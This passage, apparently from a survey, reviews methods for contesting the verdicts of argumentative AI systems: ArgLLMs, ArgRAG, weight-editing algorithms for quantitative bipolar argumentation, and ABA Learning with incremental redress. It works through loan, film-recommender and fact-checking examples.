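These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) used the same datasets and corrected a flaw in one prompt. The original prompt instructed the model to write an argument only if the claim might be true, even when the argument was supposed to attack the claim. A model could therefore return no attack on a claim it treated as certainly false, even though such a claim needed a strong attack. The correction made little difference. GPT-4o mini scored 0.748 on TruthfulClaim with a neutral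 root and 0.816 with an estimated one.

Zhou and colleagues mainly looked for a better way to score arguments than asking the model for a percentage. They tried three methods that were more elaborate, which generate ten texts and measure how well the texts agree. Asking for a percentage was the best method, or not significantly worse than the best, in all 36 combinations of model, dataset and setting. The models were small and each experiment ran once, but the result gives little reason to replace the simple method. The 0.9 that a user disputes is usually just the number the model gave when prompted for a score.

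Training the scorer can close the gap in accuracy. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, sort 750 claims into true, false and uncertain. It was right 63.5% of the time when it answered directly and 58.5% when it wrote and scored arguments with a neutral root. They then trained the scorer on claims with known labels. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the training could trace an error in the verdict back to the scores behind it and adjust them. Accuracy rose to 67.7%, still with a neutral root, compared with 65.9% for a model trained to answer directly. On a second set of real-world claims, the trained scorers beat the untrained one but not the best direct method.

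However, a trained score may be harder to contest. The researchers also checked whether scores fell as arguments got worse, using sets of arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality. The untrained scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with that order, compared with 0.709 for the most accurate trained scorer. When they trained the scorer to follow the order as well, the correlation rose to 0.921, but accuracy on the 750 claims fell back to 58.4%. A user who objects to a score of 0.9 presumably takes it as a judgment of how good the argument is, but a scorer trained to produce correct verdicts may have given that score for some other reason.

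Another group, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), tested ArgLLMs on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*. The test used 2,186 yes-or-no questions about six collections of debates and discussions, such as whether a given side won. ArgLLMs with a neutral root got 65.7% right at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2, compared with 74.4% for direct questioning. The task suits ArgLLMs poorly, since the debates already contain arguments and an ArgLLM writes its own. Han and colleagues' alternative writes arguments from each speaker's viewpoint and takes the root score from a second model. It reached 78.4%, but only 74.8% with a neutral root, so here too much of the accuracy depended on the root score.

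### What an edit is guaranteed to do

Accuracy measures the verdict before anyone objects, but contestation also depends on how the verdict changes when someone edits the graph. Freedman and colleagues call an argument *pro* if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks (zero counts as even), and *con* if the number is odd. An argument that attacks an attacker of the claim is therefore pro.

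Write c for the claim, β for the argument that the user edits or adds, and τ(β) for its base score. The claim's strength is σ(c) before the edit and σ′(c) after it. The two properties are:

- **Base score contestability:** if the user raises τ(β) and changes nothing else, then σ′(c) ≥ σ(c) when β is pro, and σ′(c) ≤ σ(c) when β is con.
- **Argument relation contestability:** the same inequalities hold if the user adds β as a new attacker or supporter of an existing argument and changes nothing else.

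Lowering a score or removing an added argument reverses the inequalities. Together, the inequalities mean that a stronger case for a claim never weakens the claim, and a stronger case against it never strengthens the claim.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties by following the effect of a change in β's base score along the path from β to the claim. Raising an argument's base score cannot reduce its strength. When an argument gets stronger, the next one on the path can only rise in strength or stay the same if the argument supports it, and can only fall or stay the same if the argument attacks it. A second attack further along turns a fall back into a rise. A tree has only one path from each argument to the claim, so the change cannot also have an opposite effect through another path. Adding an argument is equivalent to raising its base score from 0.

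One example of contestation uses a claim from StrategyClaim that Mixtral's ArgLLM wrongly labelled False. The attacking argument had a base score of 0.9, but part of its reasoning was fallacious. When a user who spots the fallacy lowers the score to 0.5, the label changes to True. With a neutral root and one argument on each side, this edit flips the label whenever the supporting argument is stronger than 0.5 but no stronger than 0.9. In another example, the user adds a second supporting argument without changing the scores, which also changes the label from False to True.

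The guarantee covers bad corrections as well as good ones. If the attacking argument had been sound, cutting its score to 0.5 would have had the same effect on the label. When the user has a stake in the outcome, as in a loan application, someone else would have to judge whether the edit is justified.

### Corrections that do nothing

Both properties use ≤ and ≥, so an edit can have no effect. With DF-QuAD, this happens when a claim already has a supporter of strength 1, because the pooled support cannot rise. Suppose a neutral root claim has an attacker at 0.6 and a supporter at 1, which gives it a strength of 0.70. If a user adds another supporter at 0.9, the strength stays at 0.70.

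Another gradual semantics, called quadratic energy, avoids this by adding strengths instead of pooling them. Let E be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. If b is the base score, then

strength = b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E)

where h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) when x is positive, and 0 otherwise. In the example, E is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and the claim gets 0.57. With the extra supporter, E is 1.3 and the claim rises to 0.81.

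Freedman and colleagues define strict versions of both properties, with < and > in place of ≤ and ≥, for any claim whose strength is not already 1. They state that quadratic energy satisfies these versions, but exceptions can occur when a base score is 0 or 1. Suppose an attacker of the claim has a base score of 1 and a supporter with a base score of 0.9, and the user adds a counterargument against the attacker with a base score of 0.5. The supporter still outweighs the counterargument, so the attacker's strength stays at 1 and the claim's strength does not change. The strict guarantee holds if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1. A designer could ensure this by keeping all base scores, including any that users enter, between 0.01 and 0.99.

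Even then, only the claim's strength is guaranteed to change, and the label may stay the same. In the Kepler example, a user might say that being controversial is poor evidence of a ban and cut the supporter from 0.85 to 0.50. The attack would then be stronger than the support by 0.2. With a neutral root, DF-QuAD gives 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the label becomes False. With the estimated root of 0.71, it gives 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.2, or about 0.57, and the label stays True. The user would have to cut the supporter to about 0.4 to flip it.

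Quadratic energy makes this correction harder because squaring shrinks small differences. With the estimated root, the user would have to cut the supporter's score almost to zero to change the label. The strict version is better at ensuring that every edit has some effect, but it does not always make a verdict easier to overturn. In Freedman and colleagues' experiments, the two formulas were about equally accurate, with DF-QuAD slightly ahead. For the Kepler claim, challenging the 0.71 itself would be most effective, but the graph contains no reasons for that number that a user could rebut.

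### Why the correction stays local

Lowering an attacker's score from 0.9 to 0.5 changes one number in one graph but leaves the language model unchanged. For the next claim, the model generates and scores new arguments, and it may produce the same fallacy and score it 0.9 again. The error can also return on the same claim. The experiments used settings that make the model's text vary between runs, so a second run may produce a different graph without the user's edit.

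ArgLLMs therefore let a person contest the reasoning in one case, but the correction applies only to that case. This may be enough for a single factual claim. It is a serious limitation for a bank that handles thousands of applications, because every applicant would have to find the same flaw in her own graph. One advantage is that a mistaken or dishonest edit affects only one verdict.

A correction affects other cases only if it changes something the system reuses, such as the general framework in Dejl and colleagues' ArgEval system. Training an ArgLLM's scorer would also change later verdicts, but *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* used labelled claims and generated data for this training, not users' objections.

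### Arguments taken from documents

The arguments in an ArgLLM come from what the language model learned in training, so a user who doubts one of them has no source to check. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes the arguments from documents instead. It builds on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question.

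ArgRAG retrieves five or ten passages and treats each as an argument. The language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then identifies which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. Those links run in both directions, so the graph is no longer a tree. All base scores are 0.5. The system updates the strengths repeatedly using quadratic energy until they settle, and it accepts the claim if its strength is at least 0.5.

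In ArgRAG, a user can contest a passage's base score, as in an ArgLLM, or its label, for example by pointing out that the model has labelled a supporting passage as a contradiction. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two supporting passages and one contradicting passage, where ArgRAG at first accepts the claim. After checking the quality of the studies behind the passages, a user lowers the base score of one supporting passage to 0.1 and raises that of the contradicting passage to 0.9. The strengths settle at 0.09 and 0.50 for the supporting passages and 0.89 for the contradicting one. Subtracting the contradicting passage's strength from the supporting passages' total gives an E of −0.30, so the claim's strength drops to 0.46 and ArgRAG rejects it.

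The proofs for ArgLLMs assume a single path from each argument to the claim, so they do not apply as they stand to ArgRAG's graphs. There, a passage can affect the claim both directly and through other passages that it supports or contradicts.

With equal base scores, ArgRAG comes close to counting passages. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) shows that an adapted version with equal scores and no links between sources always picks the answer that most sources give. Suppose three unreliable passages contradict a claim and one authoritative passage supports it. If each passage has a base score of 0.5, which ignores the difference in quality, E is −1 and the claim's final score is 0.25. If a user raises the authoritative passage's score to 1 and lowers the others to 0.2 to reflect their quality, E becomes 0.4 and the claim's final score rises to 0.57.

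The evidence on ArgRAG's accuracy is mixed. Zhu and colleagues tested it on public health claims, with passages from Wikipedia, and on claims by American presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit. Using GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages, ArgRAG was right on 89.8% of the health claims. The same model got 83.8% without documents and 67.0% with ordinary retrieval. On the political claims, ArgRAG scored 80.4%, compared with 72.5% without documents and 71.6% with ordinary retrieval.

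Han and colleagues got the opposite result with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three other datasets. ArgRAG did worse than ordinary retrieval in all six settings. The gap was widest on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, where ArgRAG with ten passages scored 62.3% and ordinary retrieval 78.0%. Letting a model estimate the base scores raised ArgRAG only to 65.8%. Ordinary retrieval made the models less accurate in nearly all of Zhu and colleagues' tests but helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash considerably on AVeriTeC, so ArgRAG may be most useful with models that conflicting documents easily mislead.

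### Tests with people

None of these papers reports an experiment in which people contest verdicts. The researchers chose the edits in the ArgLLM and ArgRAG papers as illustrations. Freedman and colleagues planned human evaluations in their first paper, and their 2026 paper still lists them as future work. The questions to be tested include whether people agree with the scores and whether the explanations help them make decisions.

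*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web application that could be used for such a study. The app shows the graph for a claim and lets a user change an argument's score with a slider. The user can also add supporting and attacking arguments, state an objection in a chat window for the system to turn into an argument, or upload documents. The app generates at most two levels of arguments, to avoid overwhelming users, and only one person can work on a graph at a time. The paper includes no user study.

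The proofs show which way the claim's strength can move after an edit. They don't establish whether people notice the flawed argument, or whether their edits correct more verdicts than they spoil. A fluent but false argument might persuade a user to overturn a correct verdict. Even a user who knows the right answer has to work out which slider to move and how far. An experiment could measure the overall effect of edits by showing people a mix of correct and incorrect verdicts and comparing accuracy before and after they make changes.

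## Changing the weights of arguments to reach a chosen result

*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm to choose the edits to an argument graph. The user specifies the result she wants, and the algorithm searches for weights that produce it, without changing the base scores. Each weight sets how much an attack or support counts.

### Weights on attacks and supports

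Attacks and supports are the edges of an argument graph. An edge-weighted QBAF gives each edge a weight from 0 to 1, and the gradual semantics multiplies an attacker's or supporter's strength by that weight before combining it with the others. An edge with weight 0 therefore has no effect, and a graph whose weights are all 1 behaves like an ordinary QBAF.

With both edge weights at 1, DF-QuAD gives the loan claim (base score 0.5) a score of 0.40, as before, because the applicant's career break (0.8) is a stronger argument than her steady job (0.6). If the bank halves the weight of the career break's attack, the career break counts as 0.40 and the claim's score rises to 0.60.

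Halving the career break's base score would have the same effect here, but Yin and colleagues treat a base score as the prior belief in an argument and an edge weight as the argument's relevance. The applicant can agree that she took a career break and still deny that it has much to do with repaying a loan. The difference also matters in practice when one argument affects two others. *Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, mentions the film *The Town*, where the argument "Ben Affleck" affects both the acting and the writing, supporting one and attacking the other. A user who disagrees only about the acting can change only that edge.

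The *contestability problem* is to find edge weights that give a topic argument, such as the loan claim, exactly a desired strength s that differs from its current strength. The arguments, edges and base scores stay fixed, and the graph must contain no cycles.

Other researchers have asked similar questions about the arguments' own starting scores, called base scores. Oren, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics*, looked for base scores that would put the arguments in a desired order. Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, looked for changes to base scores that would produce a desired order, and preferred those with the smallest total change.

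### Which results are attainable

A strength is *attainable* if some setting of the edge weights produces it. The loan claim has its highest attainable strength, 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80, when the support has a weight of 1 and the attack has a weight of 0. It has its lowest, 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, when these weights are swapped.

In a deeper graph, the topic argument is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when attacks on it have weight 1 and supports for it have weight 0. All other supports stay at 1 and all other attacks at 0, because this makes the topic argument's attackers as strong as possible.

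The topic argument can also take any strength between its minimum and maximum. Its strength is a continuous function of the weights, so it passes through every value in between as the weights change gradually from the setting that gives the minimum to the one that gives the maximum. The loan claim can therefore take any strength from 0.10 to 0.80.

Yin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a film recommender. It is adapted from a system in *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents* (Cocarascu, Rago and Toni, 2019) that turns film reviews into a QBAF. The base scores reflect reviewers' opinions, and the edge weights reflect how much each aspect of a film matters to one user. The example film scores 0.827. "Acting" (strength 0.168) and "Themes" (0.125) support it, and "Writing" (0.02) attacks it. The user thinks 0.827 is too high and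 wants 0.3. Both versions of the paper present this as a case where the user can adjust the weights, but neither checks whether 0.3 is attainable.

It is not. The example uses a gradual semantics modelled on the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a basic type of neural network. For an argument with base score b, it sets

ln(strength / (1 − strength)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + S − A

where S is the sum of the supporters' strengths, each multiplied by its edge weight, and A is the same sum for the attackers. On this logarithmic scale, 0.827 corresponds to 1.56 and 0.3 to −0.85, so the user needs a fall of 2.41. Ignoring the acting and the themes completely would lower the total by at most 0.168 + 0.125 = 0.293. Giving the writing full weight would lower it by at most another 0.02, since nothing in the graph can make that argument stronger. The total cannot fall below about 1.25, which corresponds to a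 score of 0.78.

This limit holds for any starting weights. The gradients in the 2025 paper imply current weights of about 0.95 for the acting and 0.70 for the themes, and a base score of about 0.79 for the film. The attainable range is then roughly 0.79 to 0.84. DF-QuAD would not help much, because its minimum would be about 0.77.

To reach 0.3, someone would have to cut the film's base score to about 0.25 or add at least three new attackers, even if each had full strength and full weight. The method allows neither. In their 2026 version, Yin and colleagues argue that changing base scores would be inappropriate in this setting because the scores represent reviewers' ratings, and that it is unclear where new arguments should come from. The user therefore can't express her low opinion of the film through her preferences about acting, themes and writing. With an attainability check, she would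 at least know this before she spent time adjusting them.

### How the algorithm finds the weights

For each edge, the algorithm calculates how sensitive the topic argument's strength is to that edge's weight. Yin and colleagues call this number a *gradient-based relation attribution explanation* (G-RAE). If w is the edge's weight and σ is the topic argument's strength, the G-RAE is the limit of

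(σ with weight w + ε − σ with weight w) / ε

as ε approaches 0. Their program approximates it by changing one weight by 0.00001, recalculating the strength and dividing the difference by 0.00001. The 2025 paper gives these values for the film:

| Edge | Type | G-RAE |
|---|---|---|
| Acting → film | support | 0.02408 |
| Themes → film | support | 0.01799 |
| Meryl Streep → Acting | support | 0.00133 |
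| Tom Hanks → Acting | support | 0.00095 |
| Freedom → Themes | support | 0.00088 |
| Romance → Themes | attack | −0.00066 |
| Writing → film | attack | −0.00287 |

Raising the weight of the acting by 0.01 would add about 0.00024 to the film's score. Even setting that weight to 0 lowers the score only from 0.827 to 0.802. These small effects are another sign that the score cannot get close to 0.3.

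If only one path leads from an edge to the topic argument, the number of attacks on that path, counting the edge itself if it is an attack, determines whether increasing the edge's weight strengthens or weakens the topic argument. The same rule applies to pro and con arguments in an ArgLLM. If an edge acts through several paths, some strengthening the topic argument and others weakening it, the edge's effect can reverse as its weight changes. The G-RAE then describes only the effect of a small change from the current weights.

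The algorithm uses these numbers as follows:

1. Calculate the topic argument's strength, and stop if it is within 0.01 of the target.
2. Calculate the G-RAE of every edge.
3. Multiply each G-RAE by a step size and add the result to the edge's weight, or subtract it if the strength needs to fall. Any weight that would leave the range from 0 to 1 stays at the limit.
4. Repeat, for up to 1,000 rounds. If the target is still not reached, start again from different weights.

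Suppose the loan applicant asks for the claim's strength to be 0.60. With DF-QuAD, the G-RAE is 0.3 for her steady job and −0.4 for her career break. With a step size of 0.25, each round lowers the weight of the career break by 0.1 and raises the claim's strength by 0.04. The job's weight stays at 1, the maximum. After five rounds, the career break has a weight of 0.5 and the claim's strength has reached 0.60.

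Unlike the added argument about parental leave, which also raised the claim to 0.60, the new weight records no reason for the change.

### Tests on random graphs

Yin and colleagues tested the algorithm on randomly generated graphs. In the first experiment, the graphs had 10 to 100 arguments and about as many edges, like those in published film recommenders. The researchers generated 100 graphs of each of ten sizes and scored them with the DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and restricted Euler-based semantics. The second experiment used graphs structured like small neural networks, with 8 inputs, one to three hidden layers and one output. The largest had 904 edges when fully connected.

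| | Recommender-like graphs | Network-like graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Targets reached | 100% | 100% |
| Most attempts needed for one graph | 4 | 2 |
| Longest median runtime | under 0.12 seconds | 6.44 seconds |
| Longest average runtime | under 1.5 seconds | 12.50 seconds |

The 100% success rate comes from tests in which the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed and the algorithm never had to reach an extreme value. For the film, the midpoint is about 0.81, so moving the score there from 0.827 would count as a success, though it would do little for a user who wanted 0.3.

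Some of the recommender-like graphs were also trivial to solve. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the topic argument sometimes had few predecessors or none. The way they generated the graphs implies that nothing attacked or supported it in about 13% of cases. In those cases its strength equals its base score whatever the weights are, so the minimum, maximum and target strengths are all the same.

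The experiments show that the search is fast and rarely gets stuck when an answer exists. They did not involve real users, recommender systems or trained networks, and Yin and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

### Effects on other cases

Yin and colleagues measured whether the algorithm reached the target, how long it took and how many attempts it needed. They did not measure how the new weights affected other cases. There would be no effect if a system built a new graph with new weights for every case, but in both applications they have in mind, many cases share the same weights.

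The film recommender in *When factorization meets argumentation* (2024) calculates how important actors, genres and directors are to each user and uses these weights to predict her ratings. If she contests the score of one film and the system saves the new weights in her profile, her other recommendations also change. The algorithm that changes the weights adjusts every edge whose G-RAE is not zero. A user who thinks the recommender overrates one film's acting may therefore end up with a profile that also undervalues themes.

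In a neural network, the weights are shared even more widely. An MLP can be read as an edge-weighted QBAF in which neurons are arguments and the connections between them are edges. Yin and colleagues suggest using their algorithm to debug such a network by adjusting its weights to produce the desired output for a given input. But the network uses the same weights for every input, so the correction can change its output for anyone. The procedure amounts to training the network on a single example without constraining its other outputs.

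Many settings of the weights can give the same result, so the side effects depend on which one the algorithm finds. The loan claim reaches 0.60 if the bank halves the weight of the career break, or if it ignores the career break and cuts the weight of the steady job to a third. The table shows what happens if the bank uses each set of new weights for everyone, with a short credit history counting as an attacker at 0.5.

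| Applicant | Original weights | Career break halved | Career break ignored, job cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and career break (the contester) | 0.40, refuse | 0.60, approve | 0.60, approve |
| Job and short credit history | 0.55, approve | 0.55, approve | 0.35, refuse |
| Job, career break and short credit history | 0.35, refuse | 0.45, refuse | 0.35, refuse |

The contester has no reason to prefer one solution to the other, but the second applicant loses her loan under one of them. Starting from full weights, the algorithm would find the harmless solution, but only by luck, since it doesn't take the second applicant's case into account. Choosing the solution with the smallest total change, as Kampik and colleagues do for base scores, would also give the harmless solution here. But a small change to a weight that thousands of cases share can still alter many verdicts.

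Editing shared weights therefore affects many cases, but it does not necessarily meet Dejl, Williams and Toni's definition of global contestability, which requires the revised mechanism to do better on other cases. In their 2025 paper, Yin and colleagues propose a step in that direction, called *multi-contestability*, but leave it for future work. The algorithm would receive several sets of base scores, for example one for each film or applicant, some with acceptable results and some without. It would then look for one set of weights that gives the desired result for as many of them as possible.

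### Whether the contester is right

The algorithm takes a desired result as input and requires no grounds for it. The loan claim can take any strength from 0.10 to 0.80, and the bank approves above 0.5, so the choice of weights can decide whether this applicant gets the loan. She can request a strength of 0.60 and get it. A bank manager who wants to refuse her more firmly can request 0.20 and get it by cutting the weight of her job to a third. The facts about her are the same in both cases, so being able to find suitable weights is no evidence that either of them is right.

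This matters less for film recommendations, because the user knows her own taste best. The 2025 paper gave two reasons a result might deserve a challenge: errors in the model and a mismatch with human preferences. In the 2026 version, Yin and colleagues mention only a mismatch with the user's subjective preferences, which suits their method better. A loan applicant's wish to be approved does not show that she will repay, or that the bank treats career breaks unfairly.

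The 2026 version also warns that people could use the method to secretly steer results, and calls for ways to track and expose changes to the weights. A log would show that the weight of career breaks had dropped from 1 to 0.5, and perhaps who changed it. To judge whether 0.5 is correct, a reviewer would still need evidence, such as how often people with career breaks repay their loans.

The G-RAEs could help a challenger decide which evidence to look for. The career break has a G-RAE of −0.4 and the job has a G-RAE of 0.3, so changing the career break's weight moves the verdict more than changing the job's weight by the same amount. The applicant could use this to choose what to argue about, and let whoever hears the argument decide the new weight.

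## Learned rules that gain exceptions when contested

Yin and colleagues' algorithm changes a shared weight without accounting for anyone except the person who complained. *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) presents a method that takes earlier cases into account. A program learns a bank's lending rules from past decisions. If an applicant contests a refusal, the program changes the rules so that she gets the loan, but the new rules must still reproduce the past decisions.

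### Rules that hold by default

The method uses assumption-based argumentation (ABA), which builds arguments out of rules. Unlike a QBAF, an ABA framework has no scores. It either accepts a claim or doesn't. The paper's example has four people:

| | Employed | On leave | Maternity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | yes | yes | yes |
| Bob | yes | yes | no |
| Claudia | yes | no | no |
| Diana | no | no | yes |

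The bank applies two rules, in which ← means "if" and X is any applicant:

- **Loan rule:** loan(X) ← employed(X), nobreaks(X)
- **Break rule:** breaks(X) ← onleave(X)

The table supplies the facts, such as employed(jo). Nothing in the table or the rules establishes nobreaks(X), so it is an *assumption*, which the bank takes for granted unless someone can show its *contrary*, breaks(X). An argument derives a claim from facts, rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another if its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other uses.

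The argument for Jo's loan relies on her job and on the assumption that she has had no breaks. The break rule yields an argument for breaks(jo), which attacks the argument for her loan. This attacking argument uses no assumptions, so nothing can attack it. The argument for Bob's loan is attacked in the same way. There is no argument for breaks(claudia), so the argument for Claudia's loan survives. Diana has no job on record, so there is no argument for her loan.

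In ABA, a *stable extension* determines which claims to accept. It is a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. The loan example has exactly one, which includes the argument for Claudia's loan and excludes those for Jo's and Bob's. Other frameworks can have several stable extensions or none.

### Learning the rules from two decisions

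ABA Learning derives such rules from background knowledge (here, the table) and from examples. The bank gives it a positive example, loan(claudia), and a negative example, loan(bob). The learned rules must have a stable extension that accepts every positive example and no negative one. The program gets there with four operations, which De Angelis and colleagues call transformation rules:

- **Rote learning** adds a fact about one individual, such as loan(X) ← X = claudia.
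- **Folding** replaces the individual with something the program knows about her. Claudia is employed, so the rule becomes loan(X) ← employed(X).
- **Assumption introduction** adds an assumption to a rule, so that the rule can have exceptions.
- **Fact subsumption** deletes a fact that the program learned by rote if the other rules get every example right without it.

After folding, the loan rule is too broad, because it also gives Bob a loan. De Angelis and colleagues show how the program repairs it. Assumption introduction adds nobreaks(X) to the rule. Rote learning then adds breaks(X) ← X = bob, and folding turns this into breaks(X) ← onleave(X). Folding could not have used Bob's job instead, because a rule that counts every employed person as having had a break would deny Claudia her loan.

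The break rule therefore exists only because the bank once refused Bob. Jo was not among the examples, but the bank refuses her under a rule the program learned from his case.

### When a claim counts as contested

Write c for a claim that is not among the examples, such as loan(jo). The paper defines two kinds of contestation:

- There is a contestation **by want of c** if no stable extension gets all the examples right and also accepts c.
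- There is a contestation **by want of not c** if no stable extension gets all the examples right and also leaves c out.

A contestation by want of c and a contestation by want of not c cannot both hold. The rules solve the learning problem, so at least one stable extension gets all the examples right. That extension either accepts c or leaves it out. If it accepts c, it rules out a contestation by want of c, which requires that no such extension accept c. If it leaves c out, it rules out a contestation by want of not c in the same way.

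Neither holds when two stable extensions get all the examples right but only one accepts the applicant's loan. The rules then permit both answers. If the bank acts on the extension that leaves her loan out, it refuses her, but under this definition she has nothing to contest. The definition depends on whether the rules can accommodate her claim, and that matches the bank's decision only when the rules give a single answer.

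The definition does not require grounds either, since Jo only has to want the loan. The program then searches her record for something that distinguishes her from Bob, and in the example it finds her maternity leave. If the record also showed that Jo rents her home and Bob owns his, an exception for tenants would fit the examples equally well. A person still has to check that the bank can defend the new exception.

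### An exception for Jo

The program could discard its rules and learn again with loan(jo) as an extra positive example, which De Angelis and colleagues call redress from scratch. Their alternative, *incremental redress*, keeps the learned rules and adds exceptions to them:

1. Assumption introduction changes the break rule to breaks(X) ← onleave(X), α(X). The new assumption α(X) means roughly "X's leave counts as a break". Its contrary is c_α(X).
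2. Rote learning adds an exception for Jo: c_α(X) ← X = jo.
3. Folding generalises the exception: c_α(X) ← maternity(X).

An argument for c_α(jo) now attacks the argument that Jo had a break. Nothing else attacks the assumption that she had no break, so the framework accepts her loan.

Folding could also have produced c_α(X) ← onleave(X), since Jo was on leave. But Bob was on leave too, so under this rule his leave would no longer count as a break and he would get a loan. The bank refused him earlier and has listed him as a negative example, so the program cannot excuse all leave. The table shows both versions, with two later applicants added.

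| Applicant | Original rules | Exception for maternity leave | Exception for all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | refuse | approve | approve |
| Bob | refuse | refuse | approve |
| Claudia | approve | approve | approve |
| Diana | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Employed, on maternity leave | refuse | approve | approve |
| Employed, on paternity leave | refuse | refuse | approve |

Among the original four applicants, only Jo's result changes under the maternity exception. Diana's stays the same because she still has no job on record. The exception also helps any later applicant who has a job and has taken maternity leave, without her having to complain. It doesn't cover a father who took paternity leave, so he would have to contest his own refusal.

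Now suppose the bank deletes Bob's refusal from its examples, perhaps because it discards old applications, but keeps the rules it learned from him. When Jo contests her refusal, the exception for all leave becomes a valid solution, because it accepts Claudia and Jo and no negative example remains to rule it out. The break rule would then never apply, since it covers only people on leave and the exception exempts all of them. The bank would lend to everyone with a job. The maternity exception would still be valid too, but the examples would give the bank no reason to prefer it.

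The guard also protects bad decisions, so if the bank was wrong to refuse Bob, the program will keep the mistake through every later redress. Bob can't contest it himself, because the definition excludes claims that are already among the examples. That exclusion applies only to people whose cases were used as examples. De Angelis and colleagues leave for future work the case where whoever supplied the examples changes their mind.

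The guard also depends on stable extensions. A stable extension has to attack every argument it leaves out, so each negative example forces the program to learn something that may also apply to other people. In a follow-up paper, *X-ABALearn*, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2026) tried other ways of deciding which sets of arguments to accept. One of these, the *admissible* semantics, requires only that a set be free of internal attacks and defend itself against attacks from outside. An admissible set can leave out the argument for Bob's loan without attacking it, so the program does not have to find a reason for refusing him. On a small dataset of medical diagnoses, the rules learned under the admissible semantics classified 49% of new cases correctly, compared with 100% under the other four.

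### How far an exception reaches

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In another example, under the learned rules, birds fly unless they are penguins. Three decisions are then contested together, on the grounds that a "superpenguin" and a bat should count as flying and an ostrich should not. The program exempts superpenguins from the penguin exception, makes ostriches a second exception and adds a separate rule that bats fly. Each change applies to a whole kind of animal, although each complaint concerned a single animal.

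A correction can generalise only if the record contains a feature that sets the contested case apart. In the loan model of Leofante and colleagues, the bank stores career breaks as a yes or no. With such a record, Jo and Bob would look identical. One remedy is to stop after rote learning and keep the exception that names Jo, which would get her the loan but benefit nobody else. De Angelis and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a redress whenever one exists, provided that it may leave such individual exceptions in the rules.

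The definitions also permit a stranger solution. *X-ABALearn* includes a puzzle about two people who are both Quakers and Republicans, but only the first is a pacifist. The learned rules contain two assumptions about each person, "normal Quaker" and "normal Republican", and each assumption defeats the other. This gives four stable extensions: one where both people are pacifists, one where neither is, and two where only one is. The solution counts as correct because one of the four matches the examples. Similar rules for the bank would accept Jo's loan but not Bob's in one extension and do the reverse in another, with no reason for the difference. A third applicant with the same record could not contest either outcome, because the rules would allow both.

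How widely an exception applies also depends on how the program folds. The loan example uses a single fact, maternity, but the experiments used a strategy from De Angelis, Proietti and Toni's *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) that puts every recorded fact about the person into the rule. Jo's exception would then require a job, leave and maternity, which makes no difference here. But if the bank also recorded that she rents her home, the exception would cover only tenants, and a homeowner back from maternity leave would have to contest her own refusal. The strategy avoids over-correction by making each correction narrower. It also reduces the dependence on Bob, because Jo's exception would mention maternity even without him among the examples.

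### Complaints about a reason

The method takes complaints about outcomes, but people often object to a reason. ARES, a perfume recommender that Felici, De Angelis and colleagues built on ABA Learning, handles such objections by creating an artificial example. Suppose a user's profile contains the rule that she likes perfumes with an "oriental" ingredient, and she tells the chatbot that she dislikes amber, an oriental ingredient. ARES creates a dummy perfume that contains amber, records it as a negative example, and then learns an exception to the rule for amber.

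The rules that De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2026) give in *ABA Learning with Applications to Neuro-Symbolic AI* do not support their conclusion that the profile no longer accepts any perfume with amber. The exception only stops amber from counting as a reason to like a perfume. Vanilla also counts as oriental, so the profile still accepts a perfume with both ingredients. The dummy perfume contained only amber, so it could not reveal the problem, but a second one containing both amber and vanilla would have.

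### What the experiments measured

De Angelis and colleagues compared incremental redress with relearning from scratch on six public datasets. For each dataset, the program first learned from 90% of the cases. The researchers then added ten randomly chosen examples, one at a time, and ran both methods after each addition. Every run produced rules that fit all the examples so far. The table shows the total computing time over the ten additions and the number of learned rules, without the thousands of background facts that the published totals include.

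| Dataset | Initial examples | Time from scratch | Time for incremental redress | Additions that lengthened the rules | Learned rules at the end (scratch / incremental) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute inflammations | 109 | 0.35 s | 0.03 s | 1 of 10 | 8 / 7 |
| Autism screening | 635 | 150 s | 5.4 s | 5 of 10 | 393 / 390 |
| Breast cancer | 616 | 91 s | 1.1 s | 2 of 10 | 196 / 196 |
| Chess endgames | 2,877 | 424 s | 5.3 s | 3 of 10 | 202 / 202 |
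| Mushrooms | 1,801 | 5,197 s | 36 s | 3 of 10 | 895 / 897 |
| Congressional votes | 210 | 6.8 s | 0.35 s | 2 of 10 | 57 / 62 |

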